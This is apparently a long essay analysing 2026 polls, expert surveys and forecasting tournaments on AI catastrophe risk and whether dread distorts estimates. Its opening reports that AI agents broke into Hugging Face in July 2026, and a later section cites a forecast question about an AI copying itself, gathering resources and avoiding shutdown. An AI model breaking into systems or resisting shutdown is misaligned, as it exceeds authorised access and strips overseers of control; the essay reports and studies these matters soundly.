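Autumn 2026 looks like a better test, since there were incidents as well as warnings. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that AI researchers issued a new round of public warnings in September, and that even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

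Several pollsters then reported rising worry. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) appeared on 22 September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) used a poll from 18–21 September. Its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* presented its results as a response to that week's warnings.

But the share of people who say AI is developing too fast, one of the most common poll questions, shows no clear rise. Fox News asked registered voters about it in January (*Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a figure for February, and YouGov (2026) reports one for May. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a University of Chicago research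 institute, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January | 60% | 6% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% | 2% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | 2% |
| AP-NORC (Labow) | 24–28 September | 64% | 8% |

Even the near match between February and September is partly luck. In February, 16% answered "not sure". In September, the three answers about speed added up to 99%, so hardly anyone was left undecided. Among people who gave an opinion, the share saying "too fast" fell from 75% to 65%. The fall might be real, but it is at least as likely that undecided people choose "about right" when they have to pick an answer.

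A pollster can avoid much of this trouble by repeating its own question. Quinnipiac University asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53% expected more harm, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed from March. The release gives no March figure for the question about human survival, so it doesn't show whether the 73% was an increase.

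These results could all be right. A warning about runaway AI agents gives people a reason to worry about catastrophe, but hardly any reason to think a chatbot will make their daily lives worse. Worry was also growing before September. YouGov had found that concern about AI ending the human race rose during 2025. In March 2026, 70% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University (2026) poll expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% a year earlier.

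The political divide over AI is also growing, which the national averages don't show. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said that AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. The pollsters worded the question differently, but that alone is unlikely to have widened the gap from 5 points to 22. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows a similar split over a longer period. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals who were concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

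Liberals and conservatives lived through the same incidents, so the incidents can't explain the split by themselves. One explanation, from the social amplification account, is that the two groups heard about AI from different people. President Trump, for example, opposed slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage. Some of the change could also come from people changing whether they call themselves liberal or conservative.

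None of this shows whether the warnings or the incidents had more effect. Those giving the warnings could cite the incidents as evidence, and journalists could report both in one article. A poll from August, after the break-in but before the September warnings, would not isolate the effect of the break-in either. Most participants in Engagious's July and August focus groups had not heard of it. Many Americans may have learned of the break-in through the warnings.

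The incidents were also real evidence about AI, so any rise in worry may have owed little to dread.

### Why worried people carry on as before

People who say they are worried about AI keep using it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that between April and November 2025, the share of Americans using AI every day for personal activities rose from 14% to 21%, while the share who never used it this way fell from 51% to 38%. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll in which 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, 58% had used a chatbot, and 85% of those users had found them helpful. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about a quarter of Americans used a chatbot daily by February 2026. In Britain, King's College London found that 48% of people would rather avoid AI-based technologies, but 43% expected to use AI in future.

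Fearing an AI takeover while still using ChatGPT is not much of a contradiction, because one person's decision to stop would not make a takeover any less likely. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents. People who fear misuse by others, such as terrorists, have no reason to stop using AI for everyday tasks.

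The low priority that voters give AI is more puzzling. In Jain's poll, voters who thought AI would probably end humanity were only slightly more likely than others to rank it among their top two issues (about one in 14, compared with about one in 18). Only about 2% of all voters polled both expected extinction and ranked AI that highly.

That poll was in June, and opinion may have changed by the autumn. Ortutay and Sanders write that the data centres that run AI had taken a prominent role in major political races by October, but a voter can oppose a data centre because of its electricity use rather than fear of AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Respondents didn't have to choose between AI and other issues, such as the cost of housing,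 so these results don't show that AI had become a higher priority for voters. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern about AI was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks.

One explanation is that some respondents call extinction likely without believing it, since the answer has no consequences for them. They may be expressing dislike of AI companies or just picking an answer. The inconsistent answers to the Yahoo/YouGov poll suggest that this explains some of the 53%. It probably explains less of the 20% who said "very likely".

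The forum commenter who criticised YouGov's wording was replying to someone who saw a similar pattern with climate change. In one survey, more than half of young people thought humanity was doomed, but European green parties did not get a surge of votes. These respondents, too, may not have meant what they said. But a young person who sincerely thinks humanity is doomed has little reason to vote for anyone because of it, so the example fits low efficacy equally well.

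There is plenty of evidence that Americans doubt anyone will deal with AI properly:

- In AP-NORC's September poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans.
- In the Fox News poll, 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, a view that had barely changed since 2023.
- In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.
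- The share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in 2025 to 74% in March 2026, according to trend figures from Quinnipiac University (2026).

A voter who sees no difference between the parties on AI can't do much about it by voting, however frightened they are. This explanation fits the low ranking well but fits Witte's model less well. The model predicts that people who feel helpless will play down the danger, yet most Americans still tell pollsters they are concerned. Perhaps they deal with the fear by thinking about other things and admit to it only when asked.

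In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 43% had that concern but did not choose to stop development. They may think that the chance of catastrophe is small, or that AI's benefits are worth some risk. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

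People who say AI is likely to cause extinction may still rank it low among issues because they doubt the government could prevent it, or because they don't really mean their answers about extinction. A pollster could easily test these explanations by asking the same people how likely extinction is, whether the government could prevent it, and which issues matter most to them. If doubt about the government is the main reason, people who think extinction is likely should rank AI much higher when they also think the government could prevent it. If people mostly don't mean their answers about extinction, their view of the government should make little difference.

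YouGov found that concern about extinction rose in 2025, a year in which AI use grew quickly. In August 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported growing concern among young adults, who are among the keenest users. People may also have got used to the danger, because most hear repeated warnings about AI while nothing terrible happens to them and their chatbots go on being useful. But if this habituation had made them less worried, worry should have fallen as more of them took up AI.

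Habituation could still have weakened people's fear without changing their stated opinions, since the two can diverge, as Loewenstein and colleagues argue. Someone frightened by a warning in 2023 might now answer "very concerned" out of settled belief while feeling almost nothing. These polls can't identify such people because they record opinions about the danger, not how often people feel afraid of it.

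## Expert surveys and forecasting studies: does dread distort expert estimates?

Experts know more about AI than most people who answer polls, but they disagree about the danger just as widely. One group of skilled forecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. A group of AI safety leaders put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by then at 25%. Dread might explain part of this gap, since safety researchers spend their careers thinking about catastrophe. But the groups also differed in who was recruited and what they were asked, and either difference could produce a large gap even if dread had no effect.

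### How much the estimates vary

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the best-known figures, which come from a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. In autumn 2023, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high probabilities, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The organisers repeated the survey in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods lists those results only as "coming soon".

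People who work on AI safety give higher estimates. In February 2026, the organisers of a small meeting on threats to humanity's survival polled attendees. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question covered extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause, so these estimates may include some risk from nuclear war and pandemics. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment.

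*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's views. Its 272 experts gave 18 out of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. This result is less alarming than it sounds, because a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, and single hurricanes have cost more than that. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The true total should be lower because the risks surely overlap, since one big cyberattack could count under several headings.

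Individual estimates are even harder to compare, because they differ in their time limits and conditions. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) lists this figure with two higher ones. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who agreed with Williams, but thought such measures had an even chance of happening and would cut the risk to 10%, would have an overall estimate of 40%.

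*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 survey question. Their 10% estimate is not independent of human opinion or fear, because the models learned from text that people wrote, including frightened people, and developers then trained them in how to answer. It therefore can't serve as a dread-free comparison for the experts' estimates.

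### Who answers

Selection alone could produce the gap between AI authors and safety leaders. Suppose there are 10,000 AI researchers, and that those who think AI is more dangerous are more likely to go to a meeting about the danger:

| Estimate of catastrophe | Researchers | Chance of attending | People at the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 8 |
| 25% | 1,500 | 1 in 50 | 30 |
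| 60% | 500 | 1 in 25 | 20 |

Across all the researchers, the median is 5% and the mean is about 11%. Among the 58 at the meeting, the median is 25% and the mean is 34%, the same as in the real poll of safety leaders. Nobody in this example became more frightened or changed their estimate by joining the group.

Selection doesn't show that the people at the meeting are wrong. Some may have gone into safety research because they studied the arguments and found them convincing, while others may have been anxious already and looking for a focus for their anxiety. The survey results would look the same either way. The audience at the Harvard event was probably even more self-selected. Kestin and Soares attribute the gap between that audience and the AI authors partly to self-selection, along with differences in the question and the two years between the surveys.

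Critics have said selection also inflated the AI authors' estimates. Only 15% of the researchers invited took part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Mitchell, who ignored an invitation, speculates that such surveys attract junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard".

AI Impacts has a fairly good reply. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. About 95% of people who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median estimate was still 5%.

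This protects the median better than the mean. If one respondent in 20 was an enthusiast who answered 90%, the mean among everyone else would be about 12% instead of 16.2%, while the median would hardly move. Nobody knows what the 85% of invited researchers who didn't respond think. The known differences between respondents and non-respondents don't all point the same way. Women were less likely to take part and generally expected less extreme outcomes. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia were also less likely to take part, but gave higher estimates of the risk.

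### What the question says

The survey asked about catastrophe in four ways. Each researcher got the last question below and one of the first three, chosen at random:

| What the question was about | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 19.4% |
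| An "extremely bad" long-run impact of AI that outperforms people at everything, such as extinction | 5% | 9% |

The mean in the third row should not be higher than the mean in the first. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, and the first question also covers others, such as terrorists using AI to make a virus. Yet the third mean is about 3 points higher, and with samples this large, chance would produce such a gap less than once in a hundred surveys. The same thing happened in 2022, when the mean was 20.5% for the third question and 15.7% for the first.

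AI experts seem to be making the same conjunction error in their own field that Tversky and Kahneman found in professional forecasters. Dread could be involved, because uncontrollable hazards score high on dread risk. But the third question also mentions a cause, which makes the outcome easier to explain, and the survey can't separate that effect from dread.

The mean in the last row is surprisingly low. Researchers answering that question assumed that AI would one day outperform people at everything, which should have raised their estimates of disaster, but their mean was 7 points below the mean in the first row. The difference may come from the format, because researchers had to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, and so had to think about the good ones too. Support theory predicts that this would lower the estimate for the bad ones. However, the lower mean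 might be the distorted one.

These differences are comparable in size to the likely effect of fear. Laboratory experiments suggested that frightening people might raise their average estimate by about 6 points. Rewording a question for experts, without trying to frighten them, shifted the mean by 2 to 10 points.

Another common suspicion is that merely mentioning extinction inflates the survey's estimates. Comparing the four questions can't test this, because all four mention extinction. AI Impacts points out that half of the respondents first answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, so extinction was not the only danger on their minds. Those respondents still had to estimate the probability of extinction later.

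Researchers at University College London avoided the problem by asking AI researchers an open question about what one thing worried them most. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% named existential risk, and it didn't make the top ten worries. Responsible AI UK treats this as a correction to media hype about extinction, and it does show that most AI researchers don't think of extinction first.

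Researchers who name misinformation don't necessarily consider extinction very unlikely. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance and thinks misinformation is already doing harm could easily name misinformation. The AI authors were also concerned about it. When they rated eleven worrying scenarios, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The two surveys therefore conflict much less than their headlines suggest.

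The 3% also depends on how the team sorted thousands of written answers. An answer like "losing control" could fit under existential risk or another heading, and the team acknowledges that its categories involved subjective judgment. AI Impacts puts that survey's response rate at only 4%.

A fairer test would randomly assign researchers to two groups. One would get the usual question. The other would first list the long-run outcomes they consider possible and give each a probability, without the survey mentioning extinction. If the second group gave much less probability to anything like extinction, the usual question would be introducing the idea, or at least making it seem more likely.

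### Percentages and odds

The format of the answer can matter far more than the wording. In 2023, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute reported a survey of American college graduates about threats to humanity. Some gave the chance of extinction as a percentage. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then filled in the blank in "1 in X". The second group's estimates were lower by a factor of almost a million.

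This experiment changed both the format and the examples at once. The examples were all rare events, so a person who has just read about lightning may assume that extinction is similarly unlikely. A percentage box can push estimates too high, because people tend to enter whole numbers and the smallest one above zero is 1%. Neither version is neutral, and people whose answers shift this much probably don't have a definite probability in mind.

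This makes it hard to use such numbers to measure dread. Two equally frightened people could answer 5% and 0.00001% because they got different forms.

Experts may be less easily swayed. AI Impacts argues that a researcher who believed the chance was 0.0001% would enter 0% or 1% rather than 5%. Many answered well above 5%, and 10% or 50% would be strange ways to express a tiny probability. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject had presumably come across other unlikely events, yet they gave similar or slightly higher numbers than the rest. These arguments are reasonable, but giving half of the AI researchers the "1 in X" version of the question would be more convincing.

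Researchers can also change what a number means when they report it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes experts predicting what share of their panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The institute first reported the average prediction, 23%, as the probability of that scenario, then corrected the report after readers objected. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 25% to the panel's question and 0% if asked for the scenario's probability.

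### A tournament about the end of the world

Surveys collect quick answers, so the institute also gave people months to think and argue. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, about half of them experts and half superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* describes a four-month, four-stage process that rewarded both accurate forecasts and reasons that helped others forecast well.

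The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. Months of argument barely narrowed the gap, even though the superforecasters read the experts' reasons for alarm. Either those reasons didn't frighten them, or the fear didn't change their forecasts.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes a smaller project the institute ran in 2023 to find out why people disagreed. The institute recruited 11 people sceptical of the danger, mostly superforecasters, and 11 concerned people, all experts. Over eight weeks, they read each other's arguments and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might change their minds. At the end, the median sceptic gave a 0.12% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 20%.

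Their disagreement was mostly about the longer term. One of the most useful questions they found was whether evaluators would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being switched off. They expected the answer to narrow their 20-point gap by only about 1 percentage point.

The two groups began from different views of how the world works. The sceptics thought that large changes usually happen slowly and that killing every human would be very difficult. The concerned group thought that a more intelligent species often displaces less intelligent ones, as humans have displaced many large mammals.

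The two groups agreed much more about the very long run. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics could therefore imagine AI going badly, but mainly doubted that it would go so badly so soon. A difference in dread doesn't explain this pattern very well, unless dread affects judgments about 2100 much more than judgments about later centuries.

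The project included only 22 people, all chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show what divides experts in general. It also recorded the reasons people gave, and someone could give reasons for an estimate that came from a feeling.

### Who was right about AI progress

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 of them, including four about AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened:

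| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. If we treat each result as a yes-or-no event, these probabilities give the superforecasters an average Brier score of 0.82 and the experts 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. The same general improvement in language models drove all four results, so they are not independent evidence.

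The experts' advantage also disappears outside AI. On climate technology, the experts were further off than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts in both fields expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate where progress was fast and less accurate where it was slow. Across all the questions in their own fields, the experts were about as accurate as the superforecasters.

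Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress in other contests too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews an experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. In the first year, superforecasters and AI experts both guessed too low. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters were still too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress to October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts were closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, since what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

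People who see a substantial risk of AI catastrophe have predicted AI progress fairly well. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, three quarters of the group gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes. The group's median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence, was less accurate. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Their predictions were still much more accurate than those of people who had expected little to happen.

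### What the scores say about dread

In the tournament, the correlations between participants' estimates of long-term risk and their accuracy on short-term questions were all close to zero. This is evidence against the idea that dread makes people worse forecasters in general, because if it did, those who gave the highest estimates of existential risk should have been the least accurate.

That result doesn't rule out a narrower effect. Someone might forecast hydrogen prices well but judge poorly when thinking about everyone dying, just as a good doctor may misjudge a lump on their own neck. Few people find mathematics test scores frightening, so forecasts of them are a poor test of whether fear distorts judgment.

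Worried people also have an advantage on the questions about AI progress for a reason unrelated to fear. Someone who expects AI to improve quickly has more reason to expect a catastrophe soon, so the same belief would produce both an accurate forecast of test scores and a high p(doom). The accuracy supports the belief about speed, but not the further claim that fast progress ends in disaster. Company leaders, some of whom had products to sell, expected even faster progress than most experts did.

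The superforecasters' errors should still matter to anyone who relied on their 0.38% estimate. If they chose that number partly because they expected slow progress, it was probably too low given the evidence available now. The follow-up project suggests the correction might be small, because sceptics and concerned participants didn't disagree much about the near future, but it took place before most of the surprises.

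The institute compared people's accuracy with their estimates of risk, but not with their feelings. A direct test would ask forecasters how much they dread an outcome before they forecast it, then score them on questions that resolve within a year or two. The questions should cover both harms, such as deaths from AI-assisted cyberattacks, and dull matters, such as chip prices. If dread inflates estimates, the most frightened forecasters should predict too many deaths but do as well as everyone else on chip prices. If they do as well as everyone else on both, it would be harder to attribute a high p(doom) to fear.

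Averaging forecasts does not remove a bias that most of the forecasters share. In the tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, because mistakes in different directions partly cancelled out. If nearly everyone at a meeting of safety researchers shares the same dread, or nearly everyone at a technology company shares the same optimism, the average will reflect it.

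### Calm as a source of error

Feelings can lower a risk estimate as easily as they can raise it. People who rely on the affect heuristic may take their own calm as a sign that there is nothing to worry about. They may also be calm because they haven't heard the argument for AI risk.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) supports this second possibility. It surveyed AI experts on their views and their familiarity with basic ideas in AI safety, such as why a system might avoid being switched off. Many experts who were highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to these ideas, and the least concerned were the least familiar with them. This is only a correlation, since someone who finds the subject silly won't read much about it, and knowing a theory's vocabulary doesn't make the theory true. But the finding undermines the assumption that unworried experts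 have examined the case for worry and found the flaw.

AI researchers seem quite ready to attribute other people's fears to ignorance. About 55% of those asked in 2023 thought concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Yet 58% of the researchers gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. If the people who answered the first question were typical, at least one researcher in eight held both views.

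Career interest is another possible cause of optimism. People who build AI for a living have a strong motive to believe that it won't kill anyone, while those paid to prevent catastrophe have the opposite interest. The 2023 survey gives only a little evidence on this. According to AI Impacts, researchers in industry and in universities both had medians of at least 5%, so working for a company hadn't reduced most people's estimates to zero. It could still have lowered them somewhat, and many university researchers also build AI.

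Some experts may keep quiet because they don't want to seem alarmist. In September 2026, a researcher named Coxon resigned with a warning about AI. According to Common Dreams, Coxon claimed that many colleagues in the industry privately fear that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger and several others then publicly supported the warning. They may have been waiting for someone else to go first, but Coxon's dramatic resignation may instead have frightened them, or they may have spoken before without anyone reporting it.

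More researchers now seem willing to ask for a slowdown. In 2023, 35% of AI authors said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The surveys asked different questions, so we can't tell from them how much opinion has moved, or whether any change came from new fear, new evidence or a new willingness to speak.

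An experiment could test fairly easily whether researchers are reluctant to give high estimates. Researchers at one company would each give a p(doom), half of them anonymously and half knowing that their colleagues would see their names. If the anonymous answers were higher, the estimates in the public debate would understate what people think.

Superforecasters may also underestimate the risk of extinction because they usually start from how often similar things have happened, and humans have never gone extinct. This method works well most of the time. In the tournament, individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. That assumption would also be right about extinction every year until extinction happened, so its accuracy doesn't show that the risk is low.

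### Separating the storytellers from the people who set the odds

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, call this last mistake the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet. It is the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst thing that has already happened. Avoiding it takes imagination, but imagining a catastrophe in detail can make it seem more likely than it is. They therefore propose having some people imagine catastrophes and others estimate how likely those catastrophes are.

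Their model is an exercise in which the US government has insurers estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks. One scenario has a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday, with a wind from the southwest. That exercise mainly asks what the attack would cost. Carpenter and colleagues would also ask how often to expect such an event:

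1. An agency writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe, including points at which somebody could have prevented it.
2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often such a thing would happen and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for catastrophes that have really occurred.
4. The agency combines all the estimates into an expected loss.
5. It publishes the story and the estimates, then writes a new story and starts again.

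The basic sum for each risk is frequency multiplied by average loss. Here is an invented example with one risk that has occurred and two that exist only in stories:

| Risk | Times per year | Loss each time | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major software failure (happened twice in ten years) | 0.2 | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| AI agents shut down a regional power grid | 0.01 | $50 billion | $0.5 billion |
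| Terrorists release a virus designed with AI | 0.0005 | $4 trillion | $2 billion |

The total is $3.5 billion a year. An analyst who counts only what has already happened would estimate $1 billion. Carpenter and colleagues allow that such an analyst might think of some of the other risks. If the analyst had a 20% chance of thinking of each one, the estimate would average $1.5 billion, which is still $2 billion too low.

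Now suppose the writer of the virus story becomes terrified of the virus and thinks it will happen once every 50 years instead of once every 2,000. The expected loss from the virus rises to $80 billion a year, and the total to $81.5 billion. A government that bans any technology with expected losses above $20 billion a year would ban this one based on the writer's estimate, but not on the underwriters'. Carpenter and colleagues call this "hyperanxiety" and argue that it does the most damage in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to balance a wildly inflated one.

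Separating the writer's job from the underwriters' helps only if the underwriters stay calmer than the writer, and they have to read the story. Carpenter and colleagues want the stories to be rich in detail because details help underwriters estimate the damage and show where someone could intervene. But the same details could also raise the underwriters' estimates of how often the event would happen. If they raised their estimate from one virus every 2,000 years to one every 100, the total would be $41.5 billion, and the ban would go ahead after all.

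The mathematical model in *Dark Speculation* deals with this by assuming that underwriters become more sceptical as a story becomes more extreme. The paper doesn't show that they do, but it would be easy to test. Half of a group of underwriters could read the story as a bare list of events, while the other half read the same events written as horror. If both halves gave the same frequencies, the horror writing would not be distorting their estimates.

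The underwriters could also be too sceptical. If the frightened writer was right about the virus, the calm estimate of $3.5 billion would fail to account for a disaster, and people would trust it too much because it looks official. The procedure doesn't show who is right, but it requires both sides to state what they believe, one scenario at a time, so that other people can check the estimated frequency separately from how horrifying the outcome is.

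The procedure suits power cuts and cyberattacks better than extinction. The model requires a finite average loss, and there is no agreed monetary value for the human species. Insurers who underestimate the risk of hurricanes lose money and have to correct their prices, but an insurer who underestimated the risk of extinction would never have to pay a claim, so losses would not force a correction.

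## Is dread of AI a bias or a fitting response?

Dread of AI could be both a bias and a fitting response. It is a bias if it distorts someone's judgment, and it is fitting if AI really is dangerous in the way it feels. For example, an underwriter who reads a terrifying story about an AI-designed virus may overestimate how often such attacks will happen, yet still be right to fear them.

### Explaining the fear away

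A debunking argument tries to undermine a belief by tracing it to a cause that has nothing to do with whether the belief is true. Applied to horror and AI, it runs:

1. Horror framing raises people's estimates of AI catastrophe by arousing feelings.
2. Those feelings would arise whether or not a catastrophe was likely.
3. If something would raise an estimate whether or not a catastrophe was likely, the increase is unjustified.
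4. So whatever horror framing adds to people's estimates is unjustified.

Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, watches *The Terminator* and then says 12%. If the film gave them no new reason to expect one, they should go back to 5%. But correcting for the film's effect doesn't show that 5% was too high, so it can't show that AI is safe.

There is little evidence that horror framing raises risk estimates through emotion. Roniger's frightening article raised perceived risk, but it also gave readers reasons to worry. The film villains in Bingaman and colleagues' experiment seem to have lowered support for AI, but nobody asked the participants how likely a catastrophe was. In the forecasting tournament, people with high estimates of existential risk were about as accurate on short-term questions as everyone else. Emotion may well explain some of the public's worry, but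 nobody has shown that it explains the experts' estimates.

Whether people would feel this dread even if AI were harmless depends on what causes it. A film studio can make Skynet equally frightening whether real AI is dangerous or harmless. But the focus-group participants who were horrified by the break-in at Hugging Face would not have been if no AI system had broken in.

*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that people get alarmed whether or not the danger is real. It compares fear of AI to earlier scares that proved mistaken, such as a 1964 article announcing an age of famine and a warning in the early 1970s that the earth, which now has eight billion people, could not sustain four billion.

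These cases show that alarm can arise when no disaster follows, but not that it is equally common whether or not one does. To show that, CSIS would also have to count the warnings that came true and the disasters that people prevented because they were warned. Even then, the count could not include a correct prediction of human extinction.

Other debunking arguments are about the people giving the warnings. In *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), Valentine, a longtime member of the rationalist community, suggests that many of them may carry pain from infancy and express it by describing the world as horrifying. Valentine also thinks there is a real concern about AI, and is unsure whether the theory is right. Valentine proposes reconsidering the focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels much as it did in 2025.

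The theory is hard to test because it predicts alarm whether or not AI is dangerous. The 2028 deadline doesn't help much because, as a commenter replied, most people who expected powerful AI soon were thinking of about 2032 to 2037, so they did not expect anything terrible by 2028.

In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, computer scientist Andrew Ng adds a social explanation for AI alarm to the commercial motives that other critics mention. He describes people who give a mild warning, get attention and praise for it, and become more alarmist over time. They may then feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have said. Ng concedes that motives are hard to guess and that arguments about substance matter most.

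People can explain away calm about AI in the same way. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, attributes disbelief in the danger to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of meeting information that conflicts with one's beliefs. One such belief is that smart people are in charge and will make sure everything is okay. A chatbot's friendly voice is also reassuring, whether or not the system behind it is safe.

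Boredom is no more reliable a guide than dread. Carlsmith, a philosopher who has worked on AI risk, describes finding the argument for it strong but feeling almost nothing. Nuclear war brought to mind flames and charred cities, but AI risk brought to mind only a vague idea of "nano-bots". Carlsmith once took this lack of feeling as a sign that the argument might be wrong, but now gives it less weight. People can know something without feeling its force. Soldiers may know before a war that they will see friends die and still be shocked when it happens, and people who have always known they will die can be stunned by a diagnosis.

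A danger that nobody has experienced would probably feel unreal even if it were serious. So if the debunking argument is a reason to discount dread of AI, it is equally a reason to discount calm about it, and people who feel either way have to go back to the arguments about AI.

### When a frame counts as evidence

Bayes' rule makes the test more exact. A frightening frame is evidence of danger only if people would be more likely to see it when the danger is high than when it is low. The likelihood ratio is the first of these chances divided by the second, and the rule is:

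new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A 5% probability is the same as odds of 1 to 19. The table shows what a reader who starts there should believe after seeing a frame:

| Chance of the frame if AI is very dangerous | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
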